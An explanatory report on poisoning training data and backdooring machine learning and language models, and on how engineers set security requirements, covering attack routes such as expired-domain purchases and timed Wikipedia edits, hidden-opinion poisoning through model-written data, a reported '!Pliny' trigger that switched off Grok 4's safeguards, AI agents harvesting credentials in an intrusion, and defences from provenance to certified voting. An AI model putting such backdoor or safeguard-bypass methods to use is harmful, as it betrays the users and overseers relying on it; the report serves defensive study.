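# Security requirements for machine learning systems when training-data poisoning cannot be excluded

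## How training data is poisoned and how safety engineers set requirements

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect messages that people have already sorted into junk and ordinary mail, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the sorting. Anyone who can add examples to that collection therefore has some influence over the model's behaviour. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

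Large models now train on more text than anyone can read, and no known method shows that a training set of that size is free of poisoned data. People who build, buy and license systems around such models still have to specify what those systems must withstand. They need terms from security research to describe how poisoning works, and terms from safety engineering to describe how to derive a requirement and show that a system meets it.

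### Who can reach the training data

Language models get most of their training during pretraining, the first stage, which uses text from the public web, so anyone who publishes there could supply training data. Dataset publishers often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes the same weakness in image collections stored across many servers.

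An attacker can plant text in training data by commenting on other people's websites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much training text an ordinary commenter could reach. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of the pages with short question-and-answer texts and ran the result through the tools that dataset builders use. About 72% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives roughly 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of the same open dataset. Advertisements did not work as a route because their content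 never appears in the extracted text. If an attacker needs 250 documents, a figure that Graf and colleagues take from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the attacker would have to try some 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. This estimate comes from a simulation with one set of filters, and the researchers deliberately did not test the spam controls on live sites.

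Later training stages use much smaller datasets, and different people have access to them. Fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically gather fine-tuning data from crowdworkers and open-source communities and have trouble vetting it. Souly and colleagues add that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply it. Ordinary users can also poison systems that retrain on their own traffic. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, gives the example of an image-sharing site where users report harmless pictures as violent until the moderation model learns to remove them. An employee with write access to the data can poison it directly, and a firm that sells finished datasets or trained models can poison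 them before sale.

NIST lists three documented cases of poisoning outside laboratories: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016; a campaign of millions of emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples that attackers submitted to the malware-sharing service VirusTotal. All three targets kept learning from whatever data they received. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. This argument seems weaker for models trained on the open web, where Graf and colleagues' commenter can poison the data without access to the training process.

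### Damage that shows and damage that hides

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) explains the main kinds of poisoning with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker swaps the labels on a share of the training pictures, which makes the model less accurate overall. A targeted attack makes the model mistake one chosen photograph of a dog for a parrot while it sorts nearly all others correctly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a yellow sticker to a small percentage of the training pictures and labels those pictures "parrot". The trained model then handles ordinary pictures well but classifies anything with a yellow sticker as a parrot.

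A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, sets it off. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists imperceptible image patterns, single words, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers. Researchers have also used sunglasses and earrings to trigger backdoors in face recognition.

NIST observes that developers can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning because it causes a large drop in measures they already monitor, such as accuracy. A backdoor causes no such drop, so the same tests can miss it.

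Suppose a company trains a filter to mark email attachments as safe or dangerous, using 100,000 messages that its staff have labelled. An attacker adds 200 more messages, each containing malware, the phrase "heron survey, second draft" and the label "safe". After training, the company tests the filter on 10,000 new messages and it gets 98.5% right, the same score that a clean filter would get, because none of the 10,000 contains the phrase. If the phrase occurs naturally in one message in a million, a test of that size has about a 1% chance of including it, and a single extra error would change the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. When the attacker then sends malware in messages containing the phrase, the filter passes 95% of them, which is called the attack success rate.

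The problem is worse if the company sets aside a tenth of its own collection for testing, as is common, instead of gathering fresh messages. About 20 of the attacker's messages then end up in the test set with the attacker's labels, so "safe" counts as the correct answer for each, and the backdoor slightly raises the model's test score.

A poisoned model can also pass tests on fresh data. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who outsources training and checks the returned model on data that the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer can pass this check just by keeping ordinary accuracy high. Souly and colleagues likewise note that typical evaluations of language models can miss a backdoor because the harmful behaviour appears only under very specific conditions.

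### Tampering with weights and malicious inputs

An attacker can produce the same symptoms by changing the model's parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. This can happen when a supplier ships a tampered-with model, or in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send in their own updates. Model poisoning can introduce a backdoor even when the training data is clean, so a company that vets every example but starts from someone else's pretrained weights is still exposed.

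The other attack, evasion, happens at run time and changes neither the training data nor the weights. The attacker searches for an input that a properly trained model gets wrong. People easily confuse evasion with poisoning, as stickers on a stop sign illustrate. Cinà and colleagues mention printable stickers that make a classifier misread the sign by exploiting its existing weaknesses. They also describe a 2017 experiment in which a plain yellow sticker had the same effect because the researchers had trained the classifier to respond to it. The two attacks would look much the same to a passer-by, but the second attacker installed a flaw instead of having to find one, and so could choose a trigger that is cheap, harmless-looking and easy to reproduce. Language models face a related run-time attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read.

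### From a loss to the risk that remains

Safety engineers begin with the harm a system could cause. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts by identifying losses and hazards. A loss is anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as deaths, property damage or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For example, two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, since whether they collide depends partly on things the designer does not control.

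Reversing the hazard gives the objective that aircraft must keep a minimum distance from one another. The handbook calls this a system-level constraint. Under a second constraint, if aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a device, because doing so at this stage would rule out better solutions.

The handbook also requires that hazards not refer to individual parts, so "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. "The model is poisoned" is likewise a cause, as are sensor faults and honest labelling mistakes. The handbook's later steps are the same for safety and security, and slides on STPA from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, explicitly include intentional losses. When the concern is an attacker, the equivalent of the constraint is a system-level security objective,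 which states what the whole system must not let an attacker bring about, whichever part the attacker has compromised.

Engineers place requirements on parts only after that. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the sequence. Engineers first settle the architecture, then assign the learned component its safety requirements and a grade that sets how rigorous its development must be. They then gather evidence from tests and analyses and, in many industries, write an argument that this evidence supports the claim. In the invented mail system, the sequence might run as follows.

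| Step | In the mail system |
|---|---|
| Loss | Criminals steal customers' records |
| Hazard | Code from an outside message runs on a computer that can open those records |
| System objective | No outside message may cause such code to run, even if an attacker controls the filter's answers |
| Requirements on parts | The filter catches 98% of the malware in a stated test set; the mail reader opens every attachment in a sealed-off environment |
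| Evidence | Test scores for the filter; a separate team's attempts to break out of the sealed environment |
| Residual risk | An undiscovered flaw in the sealed environment, which a named manager accepts |

The filter with the "heron survey" backdoor still meets its own requirement here, because the test set doesn't contain that phrase. Whether the system meets its objective depends on the mail reader.

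Someone must take responsibility for residual risk, the risk that remains after all measures. The US Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety*, since replaced by a newer edition, required developers to report this risk to the appropriate authority for acceptance. The newer edition, quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, also requires a user representative to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If a risk later proves larger than people thought, someone with authority must accept the revised figure. That provision matters for poisoning because published attacks keep changing what it is reasonable to assume.

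A standard definition of assurance, reproduced in the *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* of a security framework, is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Two safeguards are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Aviation has long relied on such independence to contain failures, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, a 1988 advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, lists design limits on the effects of a failure among its principles. Independence applies to people and data as well. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that a separate team collect its own data for checking a learned component, which would at least keep the attacker's 20 messages out of the test set. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019)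 lists as an open problem how far two models can be independent if they learn from the same data.

### Training data as requirements

In conventional safety software, engineers break each high-level requirement for what the program must do into low-level requirements for how it must do it, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without guessing. A learned component has no written low-level requirements. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, a position paper from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue that the training data takes their place. Their example is a drone that has to detect when it has landed on rough ground. The high-level requirement lists four states (in the air, on approach, landing, landed) and the available sensor readings, such as height and airspeed. Recordings of actual landings, supplemented with synthetic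 ones, take the place of written rules for which readings correspond to each state.

If the data serves as low-level requirements, it should face comparable scrutiny. Banks and Ashmore adapt the demands that DO-178C, an aviation software standard, makes of low-level requirements into nine areas where developers need confidence in their data. For instance, the data must relate to the intent of the high-level requirement, be sufficient, be self-consistent, and be correct in both form and meaning. They discuss poisoning under correctness of meaning, where they recommend testing for it and suggest that detection tools could strengthen the argument.

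The National Academies report likewise calls a set of training examples the specification of a learned component, and the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) observes that people often see requirements as "implicitly encoded in the data". Salay and Czarnecki (2018) raise the serious objection, in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, that a training set is no adequate substitute for a specification. It contains only some of the potentially infinite range of cases that a specification covers, and nobody can be sure that the model will control the hazard in the rest. In an earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay and colleagues are more hopeful that engineers can state a component's high-level requirements completely and trace them to hazards, and that they can specify what the training data must contain and check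 the data against that.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Salay and Czarnecki ask whether training data is good enough to serve as a specification, and they are probably right that it isn't. Banks and Ashmore's point still holds, and it is the one that matters for poisoning, because the data determines the model's behaviour even if it makes a poor specification. The attacker's 200 messages amount to a new low-level requirement that the mail filter treat any attachment as safe if the message contains a particular phrase. No engineer wrote or approved this requirement, and the high-level requirement in the project's files is unchanged. The poisoned data would also do well in most of Banks and Ashmore's nine areas. It is large enough and in the right format, and the phrase separates the mislabelled malware from the rest. It fails on intent and meaning, the two areas where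 someone has to understand what the model will learn from an individual example.

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) states that a requirement on the model, the data or both should cover every requirement allocated to a learned component, and that data requirements should be verifiable. Engineers can easily write a requirement that the training set contain no poisoned examples, but nobody knows how to verify it for a large training set.

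There are five main views on what to require when poisoning cannot be excluded. Developers can try to keep the poison out, make the model tolerate a stated amount of it, or inspect the finished model for backdoors. They can also start from the objectives of the whole system and assure each part only as far as those objectives need, or argue each system's case on its merits, without fixed assurance levels. The choice depends on how little poison an attacker needs, whether safeguards outside the model fail independently of it, and whether the system-level method is practical.

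## First view: keep poisoned data out

The most direct requirement is that no poisoned example may enter the training set. SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, calls the integrity of training data "a foundational security requirement". The main argument for keeping poisoned data out is that a poisoned model is hard to repair. Engineers have to find the bad examples and retrain, or go back to an earlier version, and even then they may not remove all the behaviour the attacker planted.

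The second argument is that the controls are familiar. Companies already keep logs, check signatures and limit who can change files. An auditor can confirm that they do so without knowing much about machine learning, but has no comparable way to confirm that a model has no backdoor.

Governments have largely taken this view. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from the US, the UK and New Zealand published joint guidance on securing the data used in AI systems. In October the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partners in seven countries added guidance on the AI supply chain, advising that, for data, prevention often works better than detection.

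### Provenance, hashes and signatures

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. The May guidance recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. If the company with the mail filter kept such a ledger, the ledger might show that one account submitted all 200 of the attacker's messages on one afternoon. An investigator who found one bad message could then remove the other 199 as well and retrain the filter.

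However, a poisoned example can have an accurate record of its origin. When Graf and colleagues' commenter posts on a website, the text does come from that website. Similarly, the agencies acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed labels attached to pictures and other media, give context about a file's origin but do not establish whether its content is true.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file that matches. A digital signature also identifies who vouched for that version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want the original dataset signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise developers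 to abort the run and audit the data.

A matching hash shows that the data has not changed since someone computed the hash, but the data may already have been poisoned by then. In its October guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication. If the attacker's 200 messages were already in the collection when the company signed it, the signature covers them too.

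### Two ways into web-scale datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that hashes do prevent. If someone buys an expired domain from an image dataset's list of web addresses, everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new owner's pictures under the original captions. The researchers called this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

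"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that $1,000 would buy control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains hosting its images had expired in the meantime.

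To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only error messages. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, kept the original captions and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time, and a variant meant to get a chosen image flagged as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

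The second route, frontrunning, exploits the schedule on which Wikipedia publishes full copies of itself, twice a month. Dataset builders use these copies instead of the live site. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before a page is copied stays in the copy. The copying program goes through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia, after allowing for the time editors take to revert changes. The median for the other languages they measured was 8.2%. They made no edits, and they expected that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

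One defence against split-view poisoning is to publish a hash of every image and have the download tool discard any image that does not match. This stops the attack, but it also discards images that website owners have only resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the check would lose about three fifths of the surviving images. Looser hashes that tolerate resizing would also let through images that an attacker designed to fool them.

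For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them from an attacker who cannot keep restoring a reverted edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%.

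Dataset publishers have adopted these defences unevenly. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with SHA-256 hashes, but the most popular download tool checks them only if the user turns that option on. Two older face datasets already had hashes, which most download scripts ignored. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. The Wikimedia researchers whom Carlini and colleagues contacted acknowledged the frontrunning weakness, but in its May 2025 guidance the Australian Cyber Security Centre still says that Wikipedia's copies are made at known times and urges collectors to randomise the order.

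Neither defence works for a general web crawl such as Common Crawl, because there is no trustworthy original from which to compute a hash and no one to review changes during a waiting period.

### Write access, approval and suppliers

Restricted write access lets only named people and programs add or change training data. Separation of duties means that nobody can both make a change and approve it. Together, they make it hard for one dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen password, to poison the data. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from a security company, advises security teams to concentrate on write access because they can do more about access than about the poison itself.

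Approval helps only if the approver can recognise a bad example. Someone who signs off a batch of 5,000 messages will probably check the format and the sender, and the attacker's messages would pass both checks. These rules also don't protect against bad content that an authorised program collects from strangers. A web crawler, for example, has legitimate write access and adds whatever it finds.

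The intake process can also give an attacker access to other internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing machine at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. A system of AI agents then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, attributed the attack to OpenAI's models. The intruders reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public datasets or models. The case supports the October guidance's advice to test outside data on isolated machines before moving it anywhere important.

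When the data or the model comes from someone else, the agencies recommend asking the supplier for a formal certificate that it is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign that without having looked very hard, and even a careful supplier cannot search a large training set any better than the customer can. The certificate gives the customer someone to hold responsible, which may matter legally, but the customer learns little about what is in the data. A list of the data sources behind a model, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends, is probably more useful. If a source later turns out to be bad, customers can find out whether their model was trained on it.

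### Filtering before training

Filtering is the only one of these controls that judges the examples themselves, and it needs something to judge them against. *SAGE* (2026) sorts existing filters by the assumptions they rely on. Some rely on the labels being correct, so they work poorly against an attacker who writes the labels. Others use no trusted information and tend to discard a lot of clean data. Many compare each example with a base set already verified as clean, which ranges from 100 examples to a fifth of the training data. *SAGE* cites a test of five such filters in which performance collapsed once less than 1% of the base set was poisoned. A defender using this kind of filter therefore first needs a base set with almost no poison in it. The filter that *SAGE* proposes learns from a small set of verified examples, some clean and some poisoned, so the defender must already have samples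 of poison.

A filter can also remove nearly all the poisoned data and still fail to stop an attack. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested a filter for voice-command systems that removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most cases and at most 8% of the clean ones. In one test it removed 99% of the poisoned recordings but left 54, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack success rate jump. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 95%. The filter would have met a requirement to remove 99% of poisoned examples without stopping the attack. Large language models could face the same difficulty if 250 documents are enough to poison them. A better requirement would limit how many poisoned examples remain, but nobody can count them outside an experiment.

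Newer filters aim to work without an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images that sets the amount to remove automatically. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations and kept considerably more clean data than some competing methods. Two limits reported in the paper matter for a security requirement. The filter also removes examples from collections that contain no poison, and attackers may adapt to it.

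Filters that search for the harmful behaviour itself can miss poisoned text that doesn't contain it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz et al., 2026) trained language models from scratch and taught them a secret response by poisoning less than 0.005% of the text. The secret never appeared in the training data, so a search for it would have found nothing.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say that it is not yet practical to prescribe exact methods. Instead, they ask developers to state which filters they used and, ideally, to supply test results. A buyer can check that a developer has done this, but the results will cover only the attacks the developer thought to try.

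### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is less public evidence of real attacks than official statements imply. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says in its October guidance that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it names no case. Vectra AI checked surveys and analyst reports for a figure on how often poisoning happens and found none. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of the first attack they had described, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one domain that a reseller was using to show advertisements, and nothing that looked malicious.

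Some people are trying to poison training data. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that feeds sabotaged training data to AI companies' crawlers. Its members reportedly work for such companies. Whether the project has affected any model is unknown. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in Chinese models. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

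The most suggestive case involves Grok 4, a model from xAI. According to Lakera, a security company, typing "!Pliny" was enough to switch off the model's safeguards. Lakera says the likely cause is that the training data contained a great many posts from X with prompts designed to defeat such safeguards, and that the model came to associate these prompts with the name Pliny. If so, social media users created a backdoor without any access to xAI.

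Other widely reported cases probably did not involve training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is too fast for retraining, so the chatbots presumably found the page through live search. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and a DuckDuckGo search summary containing the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries also draw on pages fetched at the time of the search, so controls on training data would not have stopped either mistake.

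None of these reports confirms that an outsider planted a backdoor in a deployed model through its training data. That is only mildly reassuring, since a working backdoor might never be detected.

### Owned data, web text and data written by models

Keeping poisoned data out is most realistic when an organisation produces its own training data, few people handle it and the dataset is small enough to check by hand. A spacecraft operator that trains a fault detector on readings from its own craft nearly meets these conditions. SPARTA recommends that such operators also keep trusted earlier versions of the data and the model so that they can revert to them.

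Owning the data is not quite enough, though. The mail company owns its 100,000 messages, but strangers wrote many of them, and a filter for dangerous mail has to learn from mail that attackers sent. The company can still control the labels. The "heron survey" attack depends on malware being labelled "safe", so it would fail if staff opened every attachment in a sealed environment before labelling it and reliably identified the malware. This check would not stop what SPARTA calls a clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker leaves all the labels correct.

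The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. A small firm can follow that advice, but a developer of large language models would have to give up most of its pretraining text. For organisations that use the data anyway, the agencies suggest checking that sources agree, for example by accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but an automated commenter can post on many websites, and the rule would discard anything that appears in only one place.

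A website can also show a crawler content that human readers never see. *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google may be doing this to companies that scrape its search results. The operator of a poisoned website could use the same trick, and people who visited the site to check it would find nothing wrong.

A customer who buys a model often has no training data to inspect, and a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the supplier published. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports a demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She poisoned an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, in about an hour for less than $100. Anyone could publish a model like that under a new name with a valid hash and signature.

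Data written by other models may be the hardest case, because the poison need not be visible in any single example. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to feel warmly towards a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They deleted every answer that hinted at the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise writing, with entries such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. Yet when they fine-tuned other models on it, those models began to name the target as their favourite.

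No filter in the main tests caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which these filters wrongly flag clean ones. This was true even of a language model that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, although judges of the same kind had removed every poisoned example from five earlier attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers about favourites when a tenth of the data was removed at random as a baseline. The informed filter reduced this to 64%, and having another model rewrite every answer reduced it to 60%.

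Draganov and colleagues tested only planted opinions, not insecure code, for example, and did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything. The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned data, and in most tests the attacker's model had written the entire dataset. An attacker could rarely manage that on the open web, but it is quite plausible when a company buys a ready-made set of training examples, because the supplier may have used a single model to write them all. The buyer could read every example without learning what instructions that model had received, and would have to take the supplier's word for them.

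## Second view: require the model to tolerate a stated amount of poison

Even a filter that removes 99% of the poisoned examples can leave enough to create a backdoor. If some poison will always get through, developers could train the model so that a small amount is harmless. The requirement would then be "no prediction changes if up to r training examples are malicious". Here r is the poisoning budget, the number of examples that engineers assume an attacker controls.

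The main argument for this requirement is that engineers can sometimes prove that a model meets it. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that a prediction cannot change while the poisoning stays within the budget. It covers every possible choice of malicious examples, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the poison first. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes research on other defences as a game of cat and mouse, in which stronger attacks quickly break each new defence.

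### How a vote limits the damage

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method behind many later certificates. They split the training data into k non-overlapping parts by hashing each example to a number and using the remainder after dividing by k to choose its part. The hash depends only on the example, so adding or deleting one example never moves another. They train a separate model on each part, with a fixed order of examples and a fixed random seed, so an unchanged part always produces the same model. To classify a new input, they choose the answer with the most votes from the k models and break ties with a fixed ranking of the answers.

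An added or deleted example changes only one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The vote can therefore tolerate a total number of additions and deletions equal to about half the lead.

Suppose the mail company splits its 100,000 messages into 1,000 parts of roughly 100, and each model can answer "dangerous", "safe" or "unsure". For one incoming message, 620 models vote "dangerous", 300 vote "safe" and 80 vote "unsure". If an attacker turns 160 votes from "dangerous" to "safe", the count is 460 to 460. If ties go to "dangerous", the answer doesn't change and the certificate is 160. If ties go to "safe", the 160th vote changes the answer, so the certificate is 159.

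Editing one message can change two votes, because it removes the old version from one part and may put the new version in another. The same result therefore tolerates only 80 edited messages, or 79 if ties go to "safe". If the attacker can change only the labels, and the company assigns messages to parts without using the labels, each change affects only one part, and the result again tolerates 160 changes, or 159 if ties go to "safe".

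The attacker added 200 "heron survey" messages, more than this certificate covers. If the messages landed at random, they would reach about 181 of the 1,000 parts, but an attacker who knows the hash function can reword each one until it lands in a different part from the others. The proof also assumes that one malicious message is enough to corrupt a model trained on 100 messages. This assumption is often too pessimistic, but without it the proof would not cover every attack.

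*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that the training set doesn't have to be clean for this to work. If adding 160 messages cannot change an answer, neither can removing 160 already there. The company can therefore count the votes of the models it has and work out the tolerance for each incoming message. A usable requirement might be that the filter may release a message as "safe" only if "safe" leads by more than 400 votes, and that staff check the rest. An attacker with 200 added messages could then get malware released only if models trained on the clean data would also have answered "safe", though perhaps by a much smaller lead. The certificate shows only that the poison did not change the answer, which could still be wrong.

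### Accuracy given up in the original tests

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the models classify correctly and with a certificate of at least r. The table shows how many added or deleted images Levine and Feizi's method could tolerate before certified accuracy fell to 50%. The training sets were 60,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST), 50,000 small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

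| Task | Parts | Ordinary accuracy | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, since fewer than half were right |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

With k parts the certificate can never exceed k/2, so using more parts raises the limit, but it also leaves each model with less data. With 1,000 parts, a model for the photographs learns from about 50 pictures and is right 23% of the time. Ordinary networks score well over 90% on these photographs. Even with only 50 parts, accuracy is more than 20 percentage points lower than that, and the system tolerates nine poisoned images in 50,000 for half the test set.

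The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels. All the models can share visual features learned from all the unlabelled images, and each needs only its own labels to complete its training. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the photographs was 89.0%, and the predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. A firm that takes its own photographs and pays an outside contractor to label them might reasonably rely on this version. The mail company couldn't, because strangers write the messages.

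Rezaei and colleagues later improved on this with the same models by adding a run-off between the top two answers, in which every model votes. If 60 of the 80 "unsure" models in the mail example prefer "dangerous" to "safe", the lead grows from 320 to 360. The certificate must also account for attacks on the first round, such as pushing a third answer into the run-off. Compared with the best earlier method, the run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on the digits and 4.7 on the photographs. A variant sometimes beat that earlier method with about a thirty-second of the training computation.

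Voting can also resist far more poison than the proof covers. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) applied it to mobile networks, using 15 parts, which can certify at most seven additions or deletions. Accuracy stayed around 80%, and the attack caused its intended misclassification less than 1% of the time while no more than 15% of the data was poisoned. With 40% poisoned, it succeeded 28% of the time. These results apply to the attack tested, and a different one might succeed more often with the same amount of poison.

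### Tighter and exact certificates

Assuming that one bad example turns a whole model understates how much poison the vote can tolerate, especially when the parts are large. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation. It computes how many labels an attacker would have to change to turn each model's vote, then finds the fewest label changes that would change the overall result. Suppose ten models vote eight to two, ties go to the runner-up, and turning any one model takes 60 changed labels. The attacker has to turn three models, which takes 180 changes, so the vote tolerates 179 changed labels, compared with the two that the older method would certify.

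With ten parts, this method certified half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs against 219 changed labels, and with 1,000 parts, against 173. On the digits, the figure was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all the photographs kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's method could certify no image beyond 500. Splitting the data into many small parts may therefore lose robustness that a well-chosen model already has.

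These figures cover only changed labels, and the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation in which the result of training reduces to a formula. The gap between a real network and the formula shrinks as the network gets wider, but an engineer who wants a proof about a particular product would have to account for the remaining gap.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids that approximation. Mixed-integer programming finds the best solution to a problem in which some variables are yes-or-no choices. Here, each training example has one such variable, which records whether the attacker has altered it. Equations describe every step of training and the final test, and the solver looks for the alterations that do the most damage. If it finishes, it returns the most damaging attack within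 the budget and a proof that no other is worse. If it runs out of time, it still returns a valid but looser limit on the damage.

The method currently works only on very small models. Sosnin and colleagues tested it on a single linear layer, the simplest kind of network, with training sets of 80 to 320 examples. On a set of 100 points in two interlocking crescents, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. The proof also covers only one random starting point and one order of the training data. For now, exact certification is more useful for checking faster methods on small problems than for certifying a product. In these tests, the older approximate methods guaranteed only that accuracy would be at least 0%, which is true of any model.

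### Poisoned data combined with a trigger

A backdoor attacker changes the training data and later adds the trigger to the input. Levine and Feizi's certificate compares clean and poisoned training on the same input. It can show that a message containing "heron survey, second draft" gets the answer clean models would have given it, but not that clean models would have ignored the phrase.

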